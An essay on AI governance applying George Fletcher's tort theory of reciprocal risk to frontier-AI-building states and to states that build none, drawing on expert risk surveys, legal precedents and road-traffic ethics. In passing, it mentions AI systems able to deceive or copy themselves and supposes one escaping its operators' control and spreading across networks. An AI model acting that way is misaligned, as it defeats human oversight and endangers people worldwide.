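# Reciprocal risk between AI-developing states and the complaints of states that develop none

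## Who builds frontier AI and who bears its risks

Reciprocal risk is a concept from tort law, which determines when a person who harms another must pay for it. Two parties face reciprocal risk when each endangers the other in the same way and to roughly the same degree. The American legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that such parties have no claim against each other, but that a person does have a claim if she faces a danger she does not impose in return. Fletcher wrote about private persons, but his reasoning also bears on states, particularly those that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Competing companies in two countries build nearly all of these systems. The accidents and misuse that worry experts most could kill people in every country, including countries that have never trained a model.

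### The leading developers and the distance between them

The United States and China are the leading developers of frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that the most capable models come mostly from these two countries, while the risks fall on the whole world.

American companies lead in frontier AI. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single measure of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every frontier model on that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, set a new record of 174 in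 November 2026. The previous high was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, also an American company.

More recent figures suggest a smaller gap. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured the lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 by then scored 368. These figures compare open models with closed ones, and they serve as a proxy for China and the United States only because the best open model is Chinese and the best closed ones are American. A closed Chinese model might score closer to the top than Kimi does. On the other hand, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag also depends on the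 skill. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months before.

Three to seven months is a fair estimate of China's lag behind the United States in models that the public can use. The gap in hardware is much larger. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China leads in downloadable models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count, about three months further behind than China's Kimi.

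Other countries also build general-purpose models, though weaker ones. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, had a capability score of about 135, while OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, had about 147. Schwab and colleagues treat France and Canada as borderline cases but place them outside the frontier because neither company's models reach the threshold in a 2025 Californian law, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. That threshold is a rough guide, since Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a Chinese model from September 2025, also fell below it on Epoch's admittedly speculative estimate but scored about 145. Capability seems a better test of which countries belong at the frontier.

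A minor contributor is a state that builds weaker models or supplies chips, computing power or money to frontier companies. A non-developer, such as Barbados, builds no frontier AI and supplies almost nothing to the companies that do.

Companies build frontier AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China. The US and Chinese governments can license, tax and restrict the companies on their territory. Other governments can at most set terms for the use and sale of the product, and few have done so with any force. Outside the European Union, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample with a binding requirement that developers have their models evaluated. This difference in power is a good reason to treat the two states as parties to the risk and to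 ask what they owe other states.

### How large the risk is, and who bears it

Here, "catastrophic risk" means the chance of an event that kills roughly 100 million people or more, or that is comparably bad. The Second World War killed fewer by most estimates. No one has good data on how often such events happen, so the evidence is largely expert judgement.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected judgements on 24 kinds of AI risk from 272 specialists in 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they spread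 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as before, and once assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the danger.

On the assumption of business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation it stayed above 10% for five, and it was at least 5% for all 24. The risks most relevant to a dispute between states look like this:

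| Risk | Business as usual | With cost-effective mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (systems able to deceive, design weapons or copy themselves) | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

In an AI race, states or their companies trade safety for speed to avoid falling behind a rival. The experts' figure for this risk falls by more than half with mitigations, the steepest relative drop of the four. If the experts are right, those racing could remove much of the risk at low cost, which makes the danger harder to justify to the people who bear it. The drop is only a rough indication, though, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations brief, and they acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies.

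The experts behind these percentages used a far lower threshold than the definition of catastrophic risk above: more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to institutions. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The probability of 100 million deaths presumably lies somewhere in the wide range between these two sets of figures. The Delphi figures may also be too high, because the participants were AI risk specialists with no record as forecasters, some had put themselves forward, and domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. Still, a 0.01% probability of 800 million deaths amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. An argument about who may complain requires only that the risk be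 too large to ignore, and it is too large even on the low estimates.

The figures also describe exposure, the total chance of harm people face, whoever creates it. They do not measure risk imposition, which is how much one party's conduct raises another's chance of harm. The study does not show how much of the danger comes from American companies and how much from Chinese ones.

The experts rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how vulnerable each group is to AI risks and how responsible it is for addressing them. Users of AI and "affected stakeholders", roughly the general public, scored 4 to 5 for vulnerability across nearly all the risks, but the public scored only 2 to 3 for responsibility for most of them. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 to 5 for responsibility and typically 3 to 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received the top ratings for responsibility.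 Suppliers of computing power and data were rated the least vulnerable, at 2 for most risks, and were assigned comparatively little responsibility.

These groups are defined by role rather than by country, so the category of government obscures an important difference between states that can shut down a frontier laboratory and states that can only write to it. The citizens of a state that develops no frontier AI belong to the most vulnerable group, and their government has the responsibility that the experts assign to governments but lacks the means to carry it out where the AI is built. Because 79% of the panel's members came from Europe or North America, the panel is also weak evidence of how people in the Caribbean or Africa see the matter.

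A catastrophe of this size would spread beyond the country that built the AI. People infected with an engineered pathogen can carry it abroad. Malicious code can reach any machine that runs the software it attacks. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users, for about $1,000 each. An AI system that escaped its operators' control could copy itself to computers in any country with a network connection. A model acquires its dangerous abilities in training, as Schwab and colleagues explain, and every product built on it inherits them, wherever that product runs. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Even a country that escaped the direct harm would lose much of the trade it relies on for food, fuel and medicine.

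### Permissibility, complaint, compensation and the demand to stop

The Delphi ratings of responsibility combine who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. A high rating for developers therefore does not settle what a particular victim may complain of or demand from them. Four questions about a dangerous activity are separate: whether it is permissible overall, whether a given party has a complaint, whether that party has a right to compensation, and whether that party may demand that the activity stop.

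Suppose two construction firms on the same street each keep explosives in a shed. They need the explosives to dig a tunnel that will serve the whole valley. An explosion in either shed would destroy the other firm's premises and a bakery across the road whose owner keeps no explosives.

Whether the storage is permissible overall depends on everything that counts for and against it, such as the likelihood of an explosion, the number of people nearby, the value of the tunnel and the availability of a safer site. A complaint is a party's own moral objection to the risk that someone else imposes on it, and a party can have one even if the storage is permissible overall. The tunnel may be worth the danger, but the baker may still object that she bears a large share of that danger for other people's convenience. Conversely, perhaps neither firm is in a position to complain about the other's shed,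 given its own, but the sheds may still be impermissible because they also endanger the baker.

If a shed blows up, the baker may have a right to the cost of her bakery even if the firms took every reasonable precaution and acted permissibly throughout. Some would add that the firms owe her something for the risk alone, before anything has happened. A right to have the explosives removed is separate and usually harder to establish, since removal would deprive the valley of its tunnel. A court might let the work go on, on condition that the firms pay for any damage, or it might order removal before any damage has occurred.

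Catastrophic risk changes the balance among these remedies. Compensation afterwards is nearly worthless when many of the victims are dead, the state that caused the harm may be in ruins, and no treasury could cover 100 million deaths. A state with a sound complaint would have to seek its remedy beforehand, by asking for payment, a share of the benefits, a say over safety measures or an end to the activity. Even though money cannot repair the harm, the state is not automatically entitled to insist that frontier development stop. Stopping would also take something from people who stand to gain from it, some of them in the complaining states, and their interests count in deciding what such a state may demand. The failure of compensation does make it harder for a developer to reply that it will put things right later.

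The idea of reciprocal risk bears most directly on the complaints states have against each other, and it raises two questions. The first is whether the United States and China, by endangering each other, lose the complaint each would otherwise have against the other for racing to build AI. The second is whether that mutual danger gives either of them any answer to the complaint of a state like Barbados, which bears the same risk but builds no frontier AI.

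## Two aircraft and the house below: Fletcher's theory of reciprocal risk

Courts mainly use two standards to decide who pays for an accident. Under negligence, the person who caused the harm pays only if she failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, she pays however careful she was. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, looked for a single reason why courts apply strict liability to some dangers and not others. Aircraft illustrate his answer most clearly.

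### The pilots and the homeowner

Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally. If their aircraft collide although both flew with normal care, neither has a claim. To win, a pilot must show that the other pilot flew negligently or that the other aircraft's owner neglected its maintenance, because only then did the other side create more danger than pilots ordinarily create for each other. A woman whose house lies under the flight path does nothing that could bring down a plane, so if one falls on her roof, its owner or pilot owes her compensation even if nobody made a mistake.

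American law was reaching the same result when Fletcher wrote. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements set out the common law, at first proposed strict liability for ground damage only where the aviation risk was abnormal. At its next session, it extended the rule to all aviation risks to buildings on the ground.

Fletcher used no symbols, but notation makes the comparison easier to follow. Let r(i→j) be the risk that i imposes on j, the amount by which i's conduct raises j's chance of harm. This risk is reciprocal when r(i→j) and r(j→i) are roughly equal and of the same kind, and nonreciprocal when r(i→j) is clearly greater than r(j→i) or different in kind.

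Call the pilots A and B and the homeowner H, and suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chances of death are these:

- r(A→B) = r(B→A) = 1 in 100,000
- r(A→H) = 1 in 10 million
- r(H→A) = 0

Pilot B faces a hundred times as much danger from A as the homeowner does. Yet if A flies carefully, only the homeowner has a claim, because a claim depends on the difference between the risks two parties impose on each other, not on the size of either risk. If A starts flying recklessly and the danger to B rises to 5 in 100,000, while B still imposes only 1 in 100,000 on A, then B has a claim too. If B becomes just as reckless, the risks are equal again and B's claim disappears. Fletcher used this reasoning to explain the old rule of contributory negligence, which barred careless victims from recovering damages. The homeowner keeps her claim throughout, because B's recklessness gives A no defense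 against her.

### The reservoir in mining country

Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that he reached the theory by thinking about a few leading precedents that had puzzled him. One was *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s. The defendant had independent contractors build a reservoir on his land. They failed to provide strong enough supports, and water broke through into an abandoned shaft and flooded the neighbouring coal mine, which was run by the Fletcher of the case name. The law permitted the defendant to have a reservoir and did not hold him responsible for the contractors' negligence, but the courts still made him pay.

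The judges gave two reasons, and neither satisfied Fletcher. Blackburn pointed out that water is bound to do mischief if it escapes. Fletcher objected that the same is true of the oil in a furnace tank or the fire in a fireplace, and Blackburn would hardly have imposed strict liability for those. Lord Cairns called the reservoir a "non-natural" use of the land, which Fletcher thought came closer. The reservoir was out of keeping with how people in the district used their land, and it exposed the miners to a danger that was not part of their way of life.

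Fletcher then imagined that the defendant had instead built in textile country, among numerous mills, dams and reservoirs, where each owner could flood the others. There he would leave the loss with the owner who suffered it. Strict liability would only exchange one danger for another, since each owner would worry less about an uncompensated flood and more about having to compensate a neighbour.

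The textile variation does not settle the case of a miner who owns no reservoir but works below a dozen of them. Reservoirs are normal in that valley, so a court that asked only about local custom would reject the miner's claim. But the miner can flood nobody, so for every reservoir owner, r(owner→miner) is substantial and r(miner→owner) is zero. Fletcher's wording supports either result, because he sometimes writes of the risks that prevail in a community and sometimes of the risks that the victim creates for the defendant. He also asked whether everyone or just half the community must take up crop dusting before its dangers count as reciprocal. His general principle compares the two parties, and by that comparison the miner wins however many reservoirs there are. This seems the better reading, because even when a danger becomes common, the miner does not impose it on anyone.

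### Equal security and its rival

These verdicts rest on a principle about security. The political philosopher John Rawls had proposed in 1958 that everyone has an equal right to the most extensive liberty compatible with the same liberty for all. Fletcher applied this idea to security, suggesting that everyone has a right to "the maximum amount of security compatible with a like security for everyone else". Background risks that people all impose on one another leave them equally secure, so whoever is harmed must bear the loss. An additional risk leaves its victim with less than an equal share of security, and compensation makes up the difference.

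This principle demands that security be equal and as great as possible. Comparing r(A→B) with r(B→A) tests only for equality. Two pilots who perform stunts over the same airfield are equally secure, though each would be safer if both stopped. Weston (1994), in *The Metaphysics of Modern Tort Theory*, reports the criticism that Fletcher's theory yields no determinate level of acceptable risk, and describes the level as one that the parties set by mutual threat. The criticism is correct, since two rivals could raise the danger to each other step by step, keep the risks equal, and never acquire a claim. But Fletcher meant his test to settle only who must compensate whom, and the stunts may be impermissible even if neither pilot has a claim.

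Fletcher contrasted his "paradigm of reciprocity" with a "paradigm of reasonableness", in which the court weighs the activity's benefits to society against its costs. If the benefits are greater, the victim gets no compensation. The American judge Learned Hand put the test into a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent under this formula if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Suppose an airline could spend $5 million on equipment to remove a 1% chance of a crash that would do $200 million of damage. P × L is $2 million, less than the cost of the equipment, so the airline acts reasonably in leaving it out and the homeowner pays for her own roof. Fletcher could agree that the airline was right to leave the equipment out, but under his paradigm it would still have to pay for her roof.

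In Fletcher's account, courts moved from reciprocity to reasonableness in the nineteenth century. The pivotal case was *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), in which a man trying to separate two fighting dogs raised his stick and struck a bystander in the eye. The Massachusetts court made ordinary care the test of liability. Other courts came to apply that test to dangers people knowingly created, such as streetcars that occasionally jumped the tracks. Preventing every such accident would have raised fares, so it was cheaper to let some happen. Fletcher wondered why streetcar passengers should prosper at the expense of the people the cars hit.

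The two approaches often give the same answer. If two ordinary drivers collide, neither pays, either because the risks were mutual or because driving is useful. The approaches differ when a useful activity endangers people who do not take part in it, as with overflights, air pollution and oil spills.

### Choosing the community of risk

Whether a risk exceeds the normal level depends on which group's conduct sets the norm. Fletcher called this group a community of risk. Most households in a town have pets, children or visiting friends who cause a little danger to the neighbours, and these dangers offset one another. Someone who brings an unruly horse into the city creates more danger than this. The risks of ordinary driving are reciprocal among people who drive normally. Fletcher added that negligent driving "might be reciprocal" within the narrower group of negligent drivers.

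An awkward consequence of that last remark is that almost any conduct becomes reciprocal if the group is narrow enough. Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, mentions speeding on Californian freeways, which may fail any cost-benefit test but is common enough that drivers impose the risk on each other symmetrically. On Fletcher's theory, the speeders would then owe each other no compensation for the harm it causes.

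Reckless pilots may have no claims against each other, but this consequence is tolerable as long as the group excludes the homeowner. An airline might try to include her by arguing that everyone in a modern country belongs to a community that lives with aviation, and that the risk of a falling plane is part of that community's normal background. Fletcher offered no rule against this argument, and he conceded that communities with clear membership are hard to find in a complex and interdependent society. He also left open whether risks that two people impose at different times can offset each other.

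His definition suggests that a party should count as a member of a community of risk only if she both imposes the risk on the other members and faces it from them. The homeowner does not meet this condition because she faces the danger, and may even be used to it, but does not help create it.

### Excuses, and the right to payment

Fletcher separates the question of whether the victim has a right to recover from the question of whether it is fair to make this particular defendant pay. An excuse settles only the second question.

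Fletcher's main example of compulsion is *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941). A gunman on the running board of a New York taxi threatened the driver, who jumped out of the moving cab near a crowd of pedestrians. Fletcher considers the jump unreasonable because it put more life at risk than it saved. The court still excused the driver, because nobody can fairly expect a man to stay in a car with a gun pointed at him.

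A justification, such as self-defence, means that the person had a right to act as they did, so the victim "could hardly have a claim". An excuse means that the act was wrong but that this person, under this pressure, should not have to answer for it. The pedestrians still have a right to recover, though they cannot enforce it against the driver. Fletcher thought that if the state ran an insurance scheme for accident victims, people in the pedestrians' position might therefore have priority over victims of ordinary background risks.

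Unavoidable ignorance can also excuse someone who causes harm. In *Smith v. Lampe* (1933), a man honked his horn in dense fog to warn a tug that seemed to be heading for the shore. The captain, who was expecting a signal to guide him into port, mistook the horn for it, steered towards the sound and ran aground. The man with the horn could not have known that the captain was expecting a signal.

Both excuses have limits. A defendant cannot plead an emergency he created himself. Fletcher observed that people who blast rock or dust crops can seldom plead either excuse, because they usually choose the work and know its characteristic dangers. These limits partly determine whether a state could claim that a rival's AI programme compelled its own.

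The homeowner also has a right only to compensation, not to an injunction, a court order that would ground the planes. Society may need some people to bear more risk than others, and Fletcher wanted the law to tax useful activities for the harm they do without prohibiting them. He cited *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), a pollution case in which the New York Court of Appeals treated the company's liability for damages as a matter of the parties' rights and considered the economic effect of closing the plant only when it turned to the injunction. If the cost of compensation would cripple a valuable activity, Fletcher would subsidize the activity or pay the victims from public funds rather than deny them compensation.

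This compromise works for a damaged roof. Fletcher called compensation a "surrogate" for the security that the victim has lost, and paying it makes it fair to let the planes keep flying over her. If a catastrophe is too large for anyone to pay for, Fletcher's only remaining reason for denying an injunction is society's interest in the activity.

### Does the theory describe the law?

Hurd, an American legal philosopher, calls Fletcher's article her favourite piece of legal scholarship but judges its thesis "descriptively implausible, normatively unattractive, and ultimately conceptually incoherent".

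The descriptive objection is that Fletcher's principle seems to make harm incidental, although harm is a central requirement of tort law. If the wrong lies in exposing a neighbour to more than her share of risk, the owner of an ocelot commits it on the day he brings the animal home, whether or not it ever mauls a child. People who create unequal risks should then pay for the risks themselves, much as they pay a tax, and those at risk should draw on the proceeds. Under tort law, however, a victim gets no damages until she has suffered harm, whether her claim rests on negligence, strict liability or intentional injury. Hurd adds that a scheme of payments for risk would be impossible to run. To decide whether a pit bull makes the risks between two neighbours unequal, an official would have to add up every danger each creates for the other, including the pond that might flood and the child's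 boomerang.

She also finds it puzzling that Fletcher allows excuses. She reads his principle as one about unjust enrichment, since the owner of the ocelot enjoys a benefit at the neighbours' expense. But innocence doesn't entitle a person to keep a gain, so someone who takes another person's umbrella by an honest mistake still has to give it back.

Fletcher's principle protects security, and an unequal risk can violate it whether or not anyone gains, so the umbrella is a poor guide to what he meant. In one of his leading cases, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm. The court made the shipowner pay for the $500 of damage because the ship had in effect been saved at the dock owner's expense. Fletcher deliberately set that reasoning aside and relied instead on the fact that the ship endangered the dock in a way that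 the dock did not endanger the ship. The taxi driver in *Cordas* had nothing to return to the pedestrians, so it makes sense to ask whether he could fairly have been expected to act otherwise.

Hurd's objection about the harm requirement is stronger. The best reply, which Weston makes on Fletcher's behalf, is that a moral theory does not have to match the decided cases, and that critics who dwell on the mismatch avoid the moral claim. Fletcher's defenders may then have to give up some of the article's history of tort law, which Fletcher considered its main contribution in 1986. That loss matters little in a dispute between states over catastrophic AI, since there is no body of decided cases to match. The feature Hurd criticizes is even an advantage there, because a principle that lets people object to a risk beforehand is more useful than one that applies only after people have died.

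Hurd also concedes that the theory explains some decisions that its rivals struggle to explain. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer reduced a patient's chance of living another five years, which was already below one half. Nobody could show that the delay had probably killed him, but the court allowed a claim for wrongful death. The natural explanation is that the court was allowing compensation for the added risk, but Hurd concludes that it decided the case wrongly.

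### Can anyone compare two risks?

Her conceptual objection is more ambitious. If physical laws fix everything that happens, at least for objects of ordinary size, then a bullet that misses someone's head by an inch was always going to miss, and the objective probability of a hit was zero. Risk then measures only what somebody does not know, so to compare two risks we must choose whose ignorance to use. The pilot's and the homeowner's will differ, and a point of view that belongs to neither seems to have no moral authority over either.

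If this argument defeated reciprocity, it would also defeat negligence, because Learned Hand's formula contains a probability too, as does every decision about how much care to take. The sensible course is to judge both parties by the same evidence, the best available when they acted. If a defendant could not have had that evidence, Fletcher's excuse of unavoidable ignorance applies.

Hurd grants that statistical frequencies are as objective as other scientific findings, but she worries more about how to sort risks into kinds. Fletcher had raised this problem himself. A dog may offset a neighbour's cat, but he asked whether the same holds for a car and a bicycle, or for baseball in the street and quail hunting in the woods. Hurd sharpens the problem with a man who keeps an ocelot and a neighbour who hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Ocelots pounce from high places, so both men create "risks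 from above", but so does anyone who plays golf or keeps pigeons. Similarly, a contract killer with a machine gun and a child with a frisbee both send objects through the air. Any two risks are alike in some respect, and Hurd sees no principled way to choose which respect counts.

We can judge whether risks are reciprocal by comparing the harm they threaten and ignoring the mechanism. A right to security protects a person's life, body and property, and it makes little difference to her whether a claw or a safe kills her. Suppose the ocelot's owner and the safe's owner each give the other a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. It seems right, not absurd, to call those risks reciprocal. The risks imposed by the killer and the child are not reciprocal, because the chances of death differ enormously. Some comparisons remain hard, such as a high chance of broken windows against a tiny chance of death,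 and Fletcher was right that these take judgement.

The difficulty also falls unevenly on the people who use the theory. Anyone who argues that two risks cancel out has to show that they are alike and defend a way of classifying them. The homeowner does not have to do this, because r(H→A) is zero or close to it however the danger is described.

### Is it a wrong to put someone at risk?

Suppose a woman walks under one of those safes. It does not fall, and she never learns it was there. Hurd doubts that the woman's life has gone any worse than that of someone who took another street. Freedom from harm is a good, Hurd argues, but freedom from an unknown risk that comes to nothing "seems to be nothing at all". Her maxim is "No harm, no foul". On this view, the man who hung the safe may be culpable for hanging it, but he has not wronged the woman and owes her no compensation.

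This argument is persuasive about compensation for past risks. Few people think an airline owes anything to a family whose house it flew over safely last year. The argument is much weaker against an objection to a risk that still exists. In Hurd's example, we already know that the safe held. The people who have to walk under it tomorrow don't know whether it will hold, and they can object to the gamble with their lives without claiming that it has already injured them. Tort law does occasionally recognize a claim before any injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law*, courts may order someone to stop if harm is virtually certain, though this exception is too narrow to cover a risk of a few percent.

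Hurd may reply that the people on the pavement are only pointing out that the man is culpable. A stranger in another city could also condemn what he did, but the people on the pavement can add that he did it to them, and that is enough to give them a complaint.

Fletcher's account of why reciprocity defeats a complaint is less secure. He argued that pilots waive a degree of security by taking up flying. Weston objects that this confuses two meanings of agreement, since two risks can agree, in the sense of being equal, without either person having agreed to anything. The objection succeeds, and it matters for parties who never chose to accept each other's dangers. But the theory does not need consent. A pilot who imposes a 1 in 100,000 chance of death on another is in a poor position to complain of facing the same chance in return, whether or not either accepted it. This weaker reason defeats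 only the pilot's own complaint against the other pilot. It does not permit dangerous flying or affect the complaints of people on the ground.

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral rationale for Fletcher's principle, and holds that considerations of who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from it both override the principle.

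### Why should this defendant pay?

The philosopher Jules Coleman's *Justice and Reciprocity in Tort Theory* (1975) was among the first criticisms of Fletcher's theory. Weston, who lists it with the other early replies, reports that the critics found Fletcher's formula vague and disliked his use of two baselines. Fletcher compares the defendant's conduct with the risks of ordinary life in the community for strict liability, and with normal conduct in a particular activity, such as flying or skiing, for negligence. If a court may choose between the baselines, it can apparently reach whatever result it likes.

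The choice of baseline depends on the victim. Fletcher's basic comparison is always between the risk the defendant imposes on the victim and the risk the victim imposes on the defendant. If the victim is another pilot, she imposes the normal risks of flying, so the defendant's risk is measured against those. If she is a homeowner, the baseline is lower because she imposes only the small risks of ordinary domestic life. Both baselines come from the same rule, and a court that applied the pilots' baseline to the homeowner would be wrongly treating her as a pilot.

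A deeper objection draws on a distinction in Coleman's early work, which Perry discusses in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*. The grounds on which a victim deserves to recover are separate from the grounds on which a particular injurer deserves to pay. If the homeowner has perhaps borne more than her share of risk and should not be left with a ruined house, that is a reason for someone to pay her. A public fund or a levy on all airlines would restore her position just as well. Comparing r(A→H) with r(H→A) does not seem to show why the airline whose plane happened to crash should be the one to pay, especially if it flew as carefully as the rest.

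Fletcher had drawn a similar distinction, which is why he treated excuses separately. He answered that creating the risk sets the defendant apart from everyone else who might pay, unless an excuse removes the difference. An airline that chose to fly over the house, knowing the risk, has a connection with the damage that a taxpayer lacks. Many people seem to share this intuition. In *Must Torts Be Wrongs?*, Sanders, Kugler and colleagues report four studies of accidents between strangers in which, depending on the situation, a substantial percentage of respondents held people liable who had not been negligent. The studies concerned liability without fault in general, so they support reciprocity as the reason only indirectly. Coleman later moved in the same direction, adding a principle in his 1992 book *Risks and Wrongs* that the person responsible for a wrongful loss has the duty to repair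 it.

Coleman's distinction still has some force when many parties create a danger together. If ten airlines fly over the house and debris from an unidentified plane destroys it, the homeowner's right to recover is as strong as before, but her case against any one airline is weaker. Fletcher's willingness to use public compensation schemes suggests a solution in which the airlines pay into a common fund according to the risk each creates. The homeowner would then not have to prove whose plane it was.

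## Road traffic: drivers, pedestrians and the sharing of benefits

The homeowner under the flight path is an easy case partly because she seems to get nothing from the planes. Many people who face a risk they do not impose still gain from the activity that creates it. A woman who never drives endangers almost nobody on the roads, yet lorries bring her food and an ambulance would take her to hospital if she had a stroke. If she complained about the danger from cars, drivers could point to these benefits. It is less clear that benefits can defeat her complaint the way reciprocity defeats one driver's complaint against another.

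### How unequal the danger is

In *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) put the number of road deaths in 2025 at 1.16 million. More than half of those killed were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. The latest worldwide figure for pedestrians alone is from 2021. That year, 274,000 pedestrians died, 23% of all road deaths, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue*. In the European Union, pedestrians made up 18% of road deaths in 2024 and people in cars 44%, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*.

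These shares show who dies but not who endangers whom. Fatal crashes involving a pedestrian are a better guide. The European Commission (2021) found that 98% of the people who die in such crashes are the pedestrians themselves, or 49 pedestrians for each other person killed. This ratio is far from equal, though it is only a rough measure of r(drivers→pedestrians) against r(pedestrians→drivers), because some pedestrians step out without looking and so create part of their own danger. Most drivers also walk, so over a year they are on both sides of the ratio, while the woman who never drives is always on the pedestrian side.

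No single driver adds much to a pedestrian's risk. The EU had 3,690 pedestrian deaths in 2023, according to a summary from the National Technical University of Athens. In a population of about 450 million, that is a yearly chance of death of roughly 1 in 120,000, to which well over 100 million drivers contribute. Each careful driver's share is negligible, though together the shares add up to thousands of deaths. Fletcher's comparison still favours the pedestrian, because she imposes even less risk on the driver than he imposes on her.

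A driver might answer that she is free to take up driving and impose the same risk in return. In *Reasonableness and Risk* (2025), the tort scholar Gregory Keating finds this reasoning in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a New York case about an exploding steam boiler. He explains that the court required proof of negligence even though the risk was nonreciprocal, partly because the victim was free to impose equivalent risks on others. In *Rylands*, the reservoir case, the English judges restored the balance by making the owner pay. Keating points out that the New York solution encourages everyone to raise the level of danger, while the English one tends to hold it down. The New York solution also does little for a woman who is blind or too poor to own a car, because she bears the danger of other people's driving and cannot use the permission offered in return.

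The ordinary risks of driving are just as reciprocal under a speed limit of 100 miles per hour as under one of 55. Keating therefore adds a requirement that a risk be worth running, meaning that the threat to people's lives is smaller than the good they stand to gain. Applying this requirement to the woman who never drives means considering what she herself gains.

### From a right against risk to a fair system

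*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, directly addresses when benefits justify exposing someone to danger. Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed by others to risks to our health or property, meaning a right that holds unless something weightier overrides it. An absolute right would be unworkable, because nearly everything people do creates some risk for others. Hansson looks for the conditions that override the right by proposing a rule, finding its fault and repairing it.

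His simplest rule permits a risk whenever the benefits outweigh it, no matter who receives them. This is standard cost-benefit analysis, and Learned Hand's formula for negligence has the same structure. Hansson's counterexample is a polluting plant in Sweden whose economic value to the country exceeds the total damage to health. The rule lets the rest of the country exploit the plant's neighbours, who bear all of that damage and receive only a small part of the gain.

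The opposite extreme is to permit a risk only if it brings a greater benefit to the person who faces it. Under this rule, Hansson could object to every stranger who drives through Stockholm, since their journeys are of no use to him, and they could object to his driving. All traffic and most other technology would have to stop.

Hansson therefore allows several people to face the same risk as part of one system, provided that each gains more from the system than she loses by it. For example, I let you drive, and in exchange you let me drive. This is the closest Hansson comes to Fletcher. The woman who never drives fits the rule awkwardly, because the others accept the risk in exchange for permission to drive, which she does not use. The wording of the rule still covers her if ambulances and groceries count among the system's benefits.

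So far people can trade only like for like, or "apples for apples", as Hansson puts it. He extends the rule to unlike risks with an example of two factories. You live beside a factory that makes product A, which you never use, and its emissions slightly endanger your health. A distant factory makes product B, which you do use, and endangers its neighbours. One of those neighbours uses A but not B. You and that neighbour each bear a risk for the other's benefit, though the chemicals, the products and perhaps the illnesses are different. Hansson permits this exchange, and much longer chains of such exchanges, as long as the whole social system of risk-taking works to the advantage of each person exposed.

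The rule so far would still allow a society in which one class of worker leads a protected life while another does all the dangerous jobs, as long as the second class is even marginally better off than it would be outside society altogether. Hansson therefore adds a condition of justice. In its final form, his rule permits exposure only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage.

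Hansson's starting point differs from Fletcher's. Under Fletcher's theory, neither of the two stunt pilots has a claim. Hansson would still require a justification for the danger to each of them, and he would find the stunts unjustified if neither pilot gained enough from them to make the danger worthwhile.

Let N be the woman who never drives and D a driver. Fletcher compares the risk D imposes on N, r(D→N), with the risk N imposes on D, r(N→D). Under the requirement of advantage, Hansson instead compares N's total loss from the risks others impose on her, R(N), with her total gain from the system, B(N). He requires that B(N) be greater than R(N) and that her net gain be a fair share of what the system produces. The risk N imposes on others does not enter this calculation. People may therefore impose risks on someone who endangers nobody, provided that she gains enough. Someone who endangers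 many people may still have a grievance if he gains too little for the risks he bears.

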